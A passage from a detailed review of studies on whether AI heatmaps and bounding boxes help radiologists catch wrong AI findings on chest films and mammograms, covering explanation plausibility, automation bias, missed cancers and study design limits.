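Both sides seem right about developers, but neither helps the radiologist much with a particular flag. Validation can show that about one in three dotted nodule boxes is right, as in the ChestView figures above, but not which ones.

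Literature reviews have found little agreement on whether medical AI needs to be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* counted 27 papers arguing that explainability is not an ethical requirement for AI that supports medical decisions, and 17 arguing that it is. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* examined 34 publications spanning six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

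### What radiologists saw under the colour

If readers have to work out for themselves why an AI highlighted an area, they may come up with different reasons. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*. They recruited 36 radiologists at a radiology conference in December 2019 to describe highlighted areas on 20 lung cancer screening CT scans, half benign and half malignant. An AI had classified every scan and got five wrong, calling three benign scans malignant and two malignant scans benign.

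The researchers made the heatmaps by occlusion, covering one small block of the scan at a time. They showed the radiologists the slice where the heatmap was strongest. The radiologists, who knew the AI's decision, drew boxes around areas and described them in the words they would use in a report.

The boxes fell into 41 distinct areas. All the radiologists who described an area agreed on its main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only 5 of the 41 areas (12%). But unanimity is hard to reach with about 25 descriptions per area (1,009 in total). If 25 radiologists each independently chose the usual label nine times in ten, they would all agree only about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07).

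Gandomkar and colleagues' agreement rates for groups of scans are more informative. For benign scans, the rate was 72% when the AI was right and 66% when it was wrong. For malignant scans, it was 70% and 50%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These rates mean that a substantial minority of radiologists named something different under the same colour. Where agreement was almost perfect, the area was a normal structure, such as a vessel.

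The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that explanations can add uncertainty about interpretation instead of removing it. The instructions in this experiment may have done the same. The researchers told the radiologists that the colours showed the probability of abnormality, from low to high, but an occlusion map shows how much each block affects the model's score.

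The most relevant cases are the three false alarms, where between 19 and 27 of the 36 radiologists also called the highlighted area a nodule. They used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated" and "spiculated" (having spikes at the edge), more often than for benign areas that the AI had classified correctly. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that radiologists could not rule out some of these false alarms just from seeing which area mattered to the AI. The AI's classification may have influenced the radiologists, or the nodules may have looked malignant, which could also be why the AI got them wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody described the scans without the AI.

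The radiologists did keep some independence from the AI. They used "solid" and "circumscribed", which suggest a benign nodule, more often for the false alarms than for the cancers the AI had identified correctly. Their descriptions of the two cancers the AI had called benign did not differ significantly from their descriptions of the other cancers. But the study included only five AI errors, and the radiologists saw a single slice instead of scrolling through the whole scan as they normally would.

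### Measuring plausibility at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues ran a much larger test, without radiologists, of whether a computer measure of a heatmap's plausibility separates right flags from wrong ones. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested both models on radiographs from other NIH patients, from Stanford Hospital in California, and from two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam (counted as one site).

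Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for each pairing of a film with a possible finding. The test covered 12 findings on 21,834 NIH films, 8 on 720 Stanford films and 12 on 3,000 Vietnamese films. Both models ranked the NIH films fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.847 for DenseNet-121 and 0.837 for the transformer. Even so, 47% to 66% of their flags were false, depending on the model and the site.

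To measure plausibility, the researchers used software to outline the lungs and heart, then drew a slightly larger region around them. Their measure, anatomical enrichment, is the share of the map's total value that falls in this region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers:

E = (Σ_(u in R) L(u) / Σ_(all u) L(u)) ÷ (area of R / area of the image)

Here R is the chest region and L(u) is the map's value at pixel u, with negative values left out. If the region covers half the image and holds 80% of the map's total value, E = 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1, and one entirely within the region scores 2 in this example. Dividing by the region's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. On a tightly cropped film, even an evenly spread map has most of its value inside the chest.

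Enrichment is a coarser test than a radiologist would apply. A highlighted patch on the metal letter at the edge of the film lowers it, but a patch on the wrong lung counts as much as one on the nodule.

Chapagai and colleagues set out three hypotheses before the analysis. The first was that, for the same finding, maps would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. This held for DenseNet-121 at Stanford, as described above, and for four of ten findings in Vietnam. Its maps did not become more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's maps became more concentrated in some cases and less concentrated in others.

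### Do wrong flags have less plausible maps?

The second hypothesis was that right flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The researchers tested it with an AUC, here the chance that a right flag has a higher value than a wrong one, so 0.5 again means no better than guessing. For comparison, they used the model's confidence margin, which is how far the score lies above the threshold for that finding when both are converted to log-odds. A score of 78% has a margin of about 1.27 if the threshold is 50% but about 0.17 if it is 75%.

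| Site | Model | Flags | Wrong flags | AUC of enrichment | AUC of confidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | DenseNet-121 | 9,296 | 5,908 | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| NIH | Vision transformer | 9,603 | 6,267 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | DenseNet-121 | 480 | 226 | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Stanford | Vision transformer | 679 | 330 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Vietnam | DenseNet-121 | 1,160 | 656 | 0.618 | 0.685 |
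| Vietnam | Vision transformer | 1,502 | 946 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The NIH rows cover half of the test patients because the researchers needed the other half for the third hypothesis. Enrichment was close to useless everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Vietnam, and even there the margin did better. The margin is only a modest guide, since a right flag has a higher margin than a wrong one about two times in three.

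Enrichment was even weaker at telling right flags from wrong ones within a single finding. Chapagai and colleagues examined each combination of finding and site that had at least 20 right and 20 wrong flags. For DenseNet-121, enrichment did better than chance in 3 of 20 combinations, and the margin did in 14. For the transformer, enrichment did better than chance in none of 23 combinations and worse than chance in 6, while the margin did better than chance in 18.

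On the Vietnamese films, in the setting most favourable to its maps, DenseNet-121 raised 1,160 flags, of which 656 were wrong. If a hospital could follow up only half of the flags and picked 580 at random, about 328 would be wrong. Choosing the 580 with the most plausible maps would lower that to about 292 (50.3%), and choosing the 580 with the largest margins would lower it to about 244 (42.1%).

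Neither filter is safe to use alone. The hospital would lose about 168 of the 504 correct flags if it filtered by confidence and about 216 if it filtered by the maps. At NIH, filtering by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% with every flag kept to 64.8%.

A radiologist could use the margin between the score and the threshold without a heatmap if the product displays it. Annalise's confidence bar, for example, already shows the two side by side.

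### Adding the map to the model's confidence

The third hypothesis was that enrichment would help when combined with confidence, since a weak measure can still catch errors that a better one misses. The researchers built an error detector from the margin and from how closely the model's scores for a film matched those for its mirror image. They fitted the detector with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then tested both versions on the other half and at the new sites.

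Enrichment changed the AUC for flags by between −0.0233 and +0.0048 across the six combinations of model and site. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the researchers could rule out a gain above 0.011. The largest loss was for DenseNet-121 in Vietnam, the only setting where enrichment was clearly informative about flags.

This happened because the relation between plausibility and correctness reversed between the hospitals. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat a plausible map as a sign of error. In Vietnam, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, but the detector still penalised them. Refitting it on Vietnamese cases gave enrichment a positive weight, but the gain was only 0.0091 and could have been zero.

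Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. For DenseNet-121 at NIH, typical enrichment was about 1.9 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.4 for flags of infiltration (a hazy area in the lung). In an invented example, a hospital has 100 flags of each kind, and 30 of the heart flags and 50 of the infiltration flags are right. Flags with higher enrichment are then less likely to be right. At a second hospital, 70 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are right, so flags with higher enrichment are more likely to be right. Yet right and wrong heart flags could have identical maps at both hospitals, in which case the map would not help a radiologist judge a heart flag.

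### Why a false flag looks plausible

Most of the things that trigger the classifier's patterns by mistake, such as an old scar or a rib end crossed by a vessel, are in the chest, so the strong evidence behind a confident false flag usually lies there too. Something that resembles a nodule closely enough to trigger a false flag will often lie where a nodule could be. The heatmap then accurately highlights that spot, and the result looks sensible even though the finding is wrong.

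DenseNet-121's flags had a typical enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether they were right or wrong. Fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1, which means the heatmap favoured the area outside the chest. In Vietnam, that was fewer than 35 of 1,160 flags. Even if all of these were wrong, a radiologist who rejected them would have caught only about one in twenty of the 656 false flags.

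The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were different but no more helpful. Depending on the site, 21% to 51% of its flags scored below 1, so a radiologist would often have seen colour in odd places. But correct flags had such maps about as often as wrong ones, so rejecting flags with these maps would have discarded many correct findings. Because Grad-CAM works poorly on this kind of network, the researchers also computed LIME and SHAP maps, whose AUCs were close to chance at every site (0.470 to 0.544).

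CheXlocalize found that heatmaps locate findings better when the model is confident. That doesn't contradict this, because the result came only from correct flags. Across all flags in the three-site study, right and wrong, enrichment and confidence were almost unrelated.

Chapagai and colleagues found a clearer pattern among findings the models did not flag. DenseNet-121's maps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for truly absent ones. This suggests near misses, where the model's evidence was strong but fell just short of the threshold. The margin between the model's score and the threshold already captures most of this. A product that displays maps only for flagged findings would also never show the maps for missed ones.

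A threshold can also fail at a new hospital. DenseNet-121 flagged 42.4% of NIH films with fluid in the lungs but only 0.8% of such films at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford films well. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals reset a model's thresholds on a sample of their own films before using it.

### How far the result reaches

Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, and such labels contain errors. Some NIH flags counted as false were probably correct, which could hide a real difference between the maps. Label errors can't explain the whole result, because enrichment did no better on the Stanford films, which panels of radiologists labelled. However, the Stanford sample is small, with only 10 films that show a lung lesion.

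The choice of measure is a more serious limit. Enrichment doesn't measure whether a map for an enlarged heart lies on the heart, and a finer measure might separate flags better. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between explanation methods could be informative, but didn't test this. They cite Zain and colleagues, who studied the Vietnamese films and concluded that overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

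No radiologists took part, so the results cover only where the heatmap's colour appeared. A radiologist also sees the part of the image under the colour. If the colour covers a vessel that she can follow across the lung, she can reject the AI's finding, even if the location is plausible.

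## Do heatmaps help radiologists reject a wrong AI finding?

A radiologist can reject a false nodule finding by tracing the spot under the coloured patch and seeing that it is a vessel, but only if she looks closely after the AI has already labelled it a nodule. Researchers test whether doctors do this by giving them AI advice that is deliberately wrong in some cases and recording their decisions. The best experiments also vary whether the advice includes a location.

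Results for right and wrong AI advice need to be kept separate. Suppose half of 100 flags are wrong, and a heatmap makes a radiologist so suspicious of the AI that she ignores it. She will reject more of the 50 wrong flags, but she will also lose any help from the 50 right ones, just as if she had switched the software off. A heatmap helps her check the AI only if she follows wrong advice less often and still accepts the right advice.

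### Wrong advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly wrong advice can sway radiologists. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal breast to a very probable cancer and determines whether the woman has a biopsy, a follow-up or neither. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

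| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly read between two and three of the 12 mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly, and very experienced radiologists correctly read between five and six. Experience made the most difference when the AI suggested too high a category, which is similar to falsely flagging a finding. On the researchers' measure of bias in those cases, inexperienced readers scored 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

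These figures compare radiologists' ratings when the AI was right with their ratings when it was wrong, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without help. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI product was simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital.

The radiologists also had a heatmap of the AI's evaluation, which could be on or off, according to captions published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Dratsch and colleagues had no group without the heatmap, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it helped or hurt. But the heatmap did not protect most readers from following bad advice.

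A related experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, did vary the explanations. A senior radiologist drew "artificial" heatmaps by marking the area of each mammogram most likely to count as abnormal. Red meant a high probability of cancer, yellow a low one, and green meant that the AI expected none. Some readers also got numbers showing which features of the image had contributed to the suggestion. Across two studies, 92 radiologists each read 15 examinations and judged the two breasts separately, for 2,760 decisions in total. They tended to follow the AI's suggestions whether they were right or wrong, however much explanation they had.

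Readers saw a heatmap only if they clicked a button. Many real products work similarly, but it means the experiment tested the effect of offering a heatmap more than the effect of viewing one.

### Boxes against example images

A team led from Johns Hopkins University published a larger experiment on chest radiographs in *Radiology* in 2024. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight cases online with a fictional AI called ChestAId. For each case, the doctor read a short history and looked at the radiograph for as long as she wanted. She then saw the AI's advice and could accept, change or reject it.

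Six of the eight pieces of advice were right and two, chosen at random, were wrong. The study also varied the explanation given with ChestAId's advice. Some doctors saw boxes on the radiograph around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical radiograph of the suggested disease next to their patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Three radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

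| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

Boxes helped doctors benefit from correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong, whichever explanation came with it.

The second row rests on far fewer readings than the first, and the researchers warn that they may have had too few to detect a difference. If each reading is treated as independent, the figures are compatible with anything from boxes making doctors about 11 percentage points worse at handling wrong advice to making them about 6 points better. That range includes a modest benefit, but not one large enough to halve the errors.

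One of the eight cases is nearly the reverse of the invented case. The patient had a broken rib, and the wrong advice was "pulmonary nodule". With this advice, 2 of 31 doctors shown an example image reached the right diagnosis, as did 6 of 27 shown boxes. The boxes may have helped a few doctors see that the AI had marked bone. But a rib fracture is hard to see. Even with correct advice, only 46% of doctors shown an example image and 64% of those shown boxes diagnosed it correctly.

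The opposite happened in another case, where the film was normal and the wrong advice was pneumonia in the lingula, a part of the left lung next to the heart. With example images, 11 of 28 doctors still called the film normal, but with boxes only 6 of 28 did. A box draws a doctor's attention to one spot, and on a flat picture of the chest that spot usually shows something that could look abnormal. Across the eight cases, doctors who received wrong advice did better with boxes in four and worse in four. The groups were small, so chance could explain most of these differences.

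### Faster agreement

The Johns Hopkins researchers also timed the doctors. Doctors shown boxes spent an average of 19.0 seconds when the AI's advice was right and 19.6 seconds when it was wrong. Doctors shown example images spent 22.7 and 23.5 seconds, so both groups spent less than a second longer on wrong advice. If doctors had been using the boxes to test the AI, a wrong box ought to have slowed them noticeably, because something inside it would not have matched the advice.

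The researchers defined "simple trust" as how quickly a doctor's diagnosis moves towards the AI's advice or away from it. They describe it as "reliance without verification". A doctor who agrees after five seconds scores higher than one who agrees after thirty, and one who quickly rejects the advice gets a negative score. Boxes produced more simple trust than example images did, by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

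The evidence does not quite support the label, because a doctor might agree quickly when a box helps her verify the answer quickly, as the path drawn through the maze does. Quick verification is probably not the main reason, though, because the boxes did not slow or reverse agreement when the advice was wrong.

Doctors seemed unaware of this influence, since boxes did not significantly change how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than right advice, compared with a difference of 0.39 points among the other doctors. Their vague sense that the advice was poor was evidently not enough to lead them to the right diagnosis.

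Boxes may still be worth having. Compared with example images, they led to 7.5 more correct diagnoses per 100 pieces of right advice and 2.5 fewer per 100 pieces of wrong advice, if the second difference is real. Even if half of the AI's advice were wrong, boxes would add a net 2.5 correct diagnoses per 100 cases (0.5 × 7.5 − 0.5 × 2.5). They would do more harm than good only if less than a quarter of the advice were right. However, the gain comes from doctors accepting right advice more often, not from catching the AI's mistakes.

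### Advice with and without a location

No group in the Johns Hopkins experiment received only the AI's diagnosis. Michael Bernstein and colleagues included this condition in a pilot study published in *European Radiology* in 2023. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results from a sham AI that the researchers had made wrong for 12 films, with eight false flags and four missed cancers.

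Without the AI, the radiologists wrongly asked for follow-up in 51.4% of their readings of the false-flag films, so these were difficult films. That rose to 86.0% when the AI flagged the films without showing a location, and to 80.5% when it also drew a box round the suspicious region. The box therefore removed about a sixth of the increase caused by the false flag. It made a bigger difference for the missed cancers.

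Bernstein and colleagues got the same 80.5% without any box, by telling the radiologists that the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file. A radiologist who overrules a flag on the record may worry about having to defend that decision if a cancer appears later. Some radiologists may therefore follow a false flag without believing it, and a box cannot do much for them because they already doubt the finding.

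Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations from a model instead of hand-drawn boxes in a 2023 *JAMA* study. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not radiologists. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest radiograph, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Each participant judged two patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions, and was randomly assigned to see those predictions with or without a heatmap on the radiograph.

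The participants got 73.0% of the diagnoses right without help. Predictions from a normally working AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they came with heatmaps. The researchers also tested versions of the AI with built-in systematic errors, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

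Heatmaps had a good chance of helping in this experiment, because a model that reacts to age should highlight the wrong parts of the film, and a clinician who noticed that could have discounted its finding. Most evidently did not, perhaps because few had any training in reading either radiographs or heatmaps. A chest radiologist would be better at seeing that a highlighted area is unrelated to pneumonia, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test any.

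### Studies with nothing to reject

Some encouraging results come from studies that gave readers no wrong findings to reject. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest radiographs with advice that was always correct, and varied whether the advice came with marks on the image. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, doctors in internal and emergency medicine read significantly better with annotated advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. The marks helped the less expert doctors find what the advice referred to. But doctors could also have scored perfectly by agreeing with the advice without looking at the image.

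*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Three radiologists judged 912 CT images for lung cancer without heatmaps, then judged the same images again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to about one, and they read about 25% faster.

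This result can establish little because the model was so rarely wrong. On a test set of 912 images, it missed seven cancers and raised no false flags, so it was right 99.2% of the time. If the display revealed the model's answer, a radiologist who copied it without thinking would have improved from 96.7% to 99.2%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from deferring to the model, since blind agreement and careful checking give almost the same result when the model is nearly always right. Radiologists also had no false flags to reject.

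Another problem is that every radiologist saw the heatmaps on the second reading, after already studying the same images. The 912 images also came from only 24 patients, an average of 38 each, so working out one image helped with several others. Practice alone could explain some of the extra accuracy and much of the extra speed. A fairer study would have half the radiologists start with the heatmaps, leave several weeks between readings, and include a reading with the AI's answer but no heatmap.

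In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists judged 200 suspicious breast masses, 101 of them benign, with several kinds of help, including occlusion heatmaps and the model's certainty. This study has a different limit, because the researchers had already cropped each image to the mass, so a heatmap could not show the radiologists where to look. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points with AI help of any kind. All four radiologists said their trust came mainly from the certainty figure, which suggests the heatmap contributed little.

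### The result in favour of heatmaps

The best evidence that heatmaps protect radiologists from wrong AI findings comes from a 2026 study in *European Radiology* by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his colleagues. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammography examinations alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and then with both the suggestion and a Grad-CAM heatmap. At least a month passed between sessions.

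The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category, so each radiologist saw 60 wrong suggestions per session. Half of these appeared before the radiologist had decided, and half appeared after a first reading. With six radiologists, that gives 180 readings of each kind.

| When the wrong advice appeared | Followed without heatmaps | Followed with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
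| Before the radiologist's own decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps roughly halved how often radiologists accepted a wrong AI suggestion. The rate fell most among the least experienced readers, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI's advice came first. Among the most experienced, it fell from 30.0% to about one in six. Each percentage is based on only two readers and 60 readings, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers urge caution about these figures.

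The radiologists do not seem to have achieved this by ignoring the AI. On the examinations with unaltered advice, they were right 86.2% of the time working alone and 90.1% of the time with the advice and heatmaps. The results lack a comparison with unaltered advice without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps reduced the benefit of good advice.

The researchers also estimated the effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and cases. The result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of following wrong advice in the two conditions, where 1 means no difference. For advice that came first, the odds ratio was 0.56, with an uncertainty range of 0.44 to 0.71. The raw counts give a larger effect, with an odds ratio of about 0.38 ((32 ÷ 148) ÷ (65 ÷ 115)). An odds ratio of 0.56 would correspond roughly to a fall from 36% to 24%, which is still a substantial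 reduction of about a third, while the raw counts show a fall to 18%, or about a half.

### Whether the design helped the heatmaps

AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions sequential and lists the heatmaps last. If all six radiologists worked in that order, they were reading the same mammograms for the third time when the maps appeared. A month is long enough to forget most individual images, but not to forget that the software was unreliable after a whole session with an AI that was wrong three times in ten. Some of the fall from 65 to 32 could therefore be due to growing suspicion of the AI rather than the maps. An experiment that varied the order would remove this doubt.

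How the researchers created the errors could matter even more. They changed the suggested category, but AuntMinnieEurope describes no change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, the radiologists saw wrong advice next to a map of the evidence for the right advice, and that mismatch might have helped them notice the error.

If the model gave a mass a high category and the researchers lowered it by one before showing it to the radiologist, the heatmap would still be bright over the mass. If the model found nothing of note and the researchers raised the category, the colour might be scattered over ordinary tissue, with no obvious lesion to justify the advice. In either case, a careful radiologist could sense that the heatmap did not match the suggested category.

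When a classifier makes a real error, its heatmap tends to agree with its wrong advice, as it did for DenseNet-121 in the three-site chest study. If the classifier mistakes a benign mass for a cancer, its score and its Grad-CAM map both come from the same mistaken evidence. The Milan result may therefore largely measure how well radiologists spot a contradiction that the researchers introduced.

The result would still show that radiologists look at heatmaps and can use them to overrule an AI when the maps contain information that the advice does not. The experiments with hand-drawn explanations did not show this much. But the result would not show that the heatmaps in an ordinary product contain such information.

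Pesapane cautions in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. About one in six altered suggestions still misled the radiologists when heatmaps were on the screen. He and his colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have misinterpreted the patterns, given too much weight to the AI's confidence, or relied on mental shortcuts when short of time.

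### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared displays when the AI's advice was wrong used different errors, displays and measures of harm, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

| Experiment | How the researchers made the advice wrong | Display | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Substituted another diagnosis | Boxes drawn by radiologists | 26.1% correct (example images instead) | 23.6% correct |
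| Bernstein | Reported cancer on films without it | Box from a sham AI | 86.0% needless follow-up | 80.5% needless follow-up |
| Jabbour | Built a bias into the AI | Heatmap | Accuracy down 11.3 points | Accuracy down 9.1 points |
| Pesapane | Moved the category by one step | Grad-CAM heatmap | 36.1% followed | 17.8% followed |

The size and type of error probably explain part of the gap. A one-step change of category alters only how suspicious the lesion is rated, not where it is. Location is little help in judging suspicion, since a mass that needs follow-up and one that needs a biopsy can sit in the same place. This makes the large benefit in Milan more surprising, and the possible conflict between map and advice a more likely explanation. With a false nodule on a chest film, by contrast, the reader has to decide whether anything is there at all. A box at least shows her where to look,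 which may be why Bernstein's radiologists did slightly better with one.

Some false prompts are also easier to dismiss than the ones researchers invent. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, 14 of which had a false alarm from the AI. According to an accompanying editorial, experienced readers judged these false prompts well but coped badly when the AI missed a cancer. Breast radiologists see harmless calcifications every day and have practice in rejecting marks on them, which would protect them whether or not the AI explained its finding well.

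The experiments also differ in how experienced their readers were. Of the 220 doctors in the Johns Hopkins study, 166 were residents, still in specialist training, and only 40 were fully qualified in their specialty, so its results may understate how well a senior chest radiologist would do. But Dratsch's very experienced readers still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms with a heatmap available. Among doctors who received correct advice in the Johns Hopkins study, boxes helped radiologists only when the AI reported low confidence, and helped the other doctors only when it reported high confidence. The researchers suspect that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the other doctors, while radiologists were sceptical of example images when the AI reported low confidence.

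Hand-drawn boxes are a fairly realistic test of false flags, because a plausible box on a wrong diagnosis is close to what a radiologist would face with real software. They favour the AI more when its advice is right, because a radiologist placed each box where another radiologist would expect it. Real heatmaps often miss the finding even when the AI is right, as Cerekci and colleagues found on mammograms. A radiologist who often sees colour in the wrong place may come to distrust the software in general. She would then follow less wrong advice but also discard some right advice, so counting only the wrong advice would make the heatmaps look successful.

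None of these experiments reproduced a hospital's working day. The Johns Hopkins participants read eight films online, without a queue of patients or the consequences of an error, and looked at each piece of advice for about 20 seconds. If boxes led to quicker agreement under those conditions, they could well do so when a radiologist has 60 more films to read. But time pressure might also make it more useful to show the location of a finding, since a tired radiologist can miss a nodule that she would recognise if her eye were drawn to it. None of these studies varied both time pressure and whether the AI marked a location.

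Reading the image before seeing the AI's advice offered little protection against wrong advice. In Milan, radiologists followed wrong advice in 65 cases when it came first and in 61 when it came after their own reading. The Johns Hopkins doctors all studied the film first, though they did not have to write down an initial opinion, and most still made a wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists record their own impression before they see the AI's, so that they and others can see any later change. RSNA reports similar advice from Dratsch, who thinks that users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. He also suggests showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons.

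A better test would use real false flags from a product that hospitals buy, shown in the maker's own display, rather than errors inserted by researchers. Each radiologist would see some flags with a location and some without, in an order that varies between radiologists. The test would also include enough correct flags to reveal any loss of trust in good advice. This experiment is feasible. It would need roughly 330 readings of false flags with the location and 330 without to detect a fall from 36% to 26% in the share of false flags that radiologists accept. For example, 12 radiologists could each read 56 false flags. In practice, it would need somewhat more readings because those by the same radiologist resemble one another.

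## What happens to the parts of the image that are not marked?

In most of these experiments, the wrong advice gave doctors something to reject, such as a box marking a rib as broken. When the AI misses a finding, there is usually no mark to reject. In the invented case, the radiologist has to notice the air around the man's left lung herself while an orange patch draws her eye to the other side of his chest.

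### How much a clean image is worth

A region may be unmarked because nothing is wrong there. It may also be unmarked because the software's score for an abnormality fell just short of the threshold, because the maker never trained the software to find that abnormality, or because the product names the finding without showing where it is, as Annalise's does with gas under the diaphragm. ChestView prints a list of the abnormalities it looks for, but this only helps a doctor identify those the software wasn't trained to find.

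The absence of a box is still evidence against a nodule. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 patients have a nodule. At ChestView's lower threshold, about 917 films would have no nodule box, and about 9 of those patients would have a nodule (50 × 0.171). The chance of a nodule therefore falls from 5% to about 1% when the software draws no box. A radiologist is right to be less suspicious of a film with no box, but if she also searches it less carefully, she may miss the nodules in the remaining nine patients, which only her own search can find.

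### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured what happens to such cases on mammograms. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose cases on which the software often failed. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and falsely marked 14 normal ones. It had found the cancer in another 26 and left 6 normal cases unmarked.

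Readers recalled a median of 71% of the 14 missed cancers for further tests without AI (about ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six).

If chest radiologists behaved the same way, they would find about six of the nine nodules that ChestView missed if they read the images without the software, and three or four if they read with it. To make up for that loss, the software would have to help them find about three more of the 41 nodules it marks. That seems achievable, so a tool can cause this kind of error and still be worth having.

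The readers did better with the software on the 14 normal cases where it gave false prompts. Their median specificity, the share of normal cases they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39%, or from three cases to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. Only two marked anything after the software put three prompts on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

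With the software on, the readers recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer women without it. They may simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would raise specificity without any skill at rejecting prompts. The editorial mentioned earlier, which Hall quotes, instead credited the readers with good judgement of these prompts. Only six normal cases had no prompts, which is too few to show which explanation is right.

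The experiment has other limits. The prompts came from one company's product, which outlined regions and scored them instead of producing saliency maps, although an unmarked region looks the same with either. The readers had little experience of using AI. They all read the cases without it first, so some of the improvement on normal cases could come from having seen them before. Seeing the cases before should also have helped them find cancers, so it is unlikely to explain the fall in sensitivity.

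Cancer was also far more common in this study than in screening. Two thirds of the women had it, whereas cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of screening cases, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *The message matters* explains that people miss rare targets disproportionately often. A radiologist in a screening clinic may therefore already be more likely to overlook a cancer, even before the software fails to mark it.

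### Taking on the software's threshold

An earlier experiment in Sweden produced a similar shift on a larger set of cases. Three breast radiologists read screening mammograms of 758 women from Karolinska University Hospital, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each case separately, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's marks and scores.

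| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 307 of 379 (81%) | 284 of 379 (75%) |
| Healthy women not recalled | 255 of 379 (67%) | 326 of 379 (86%) |

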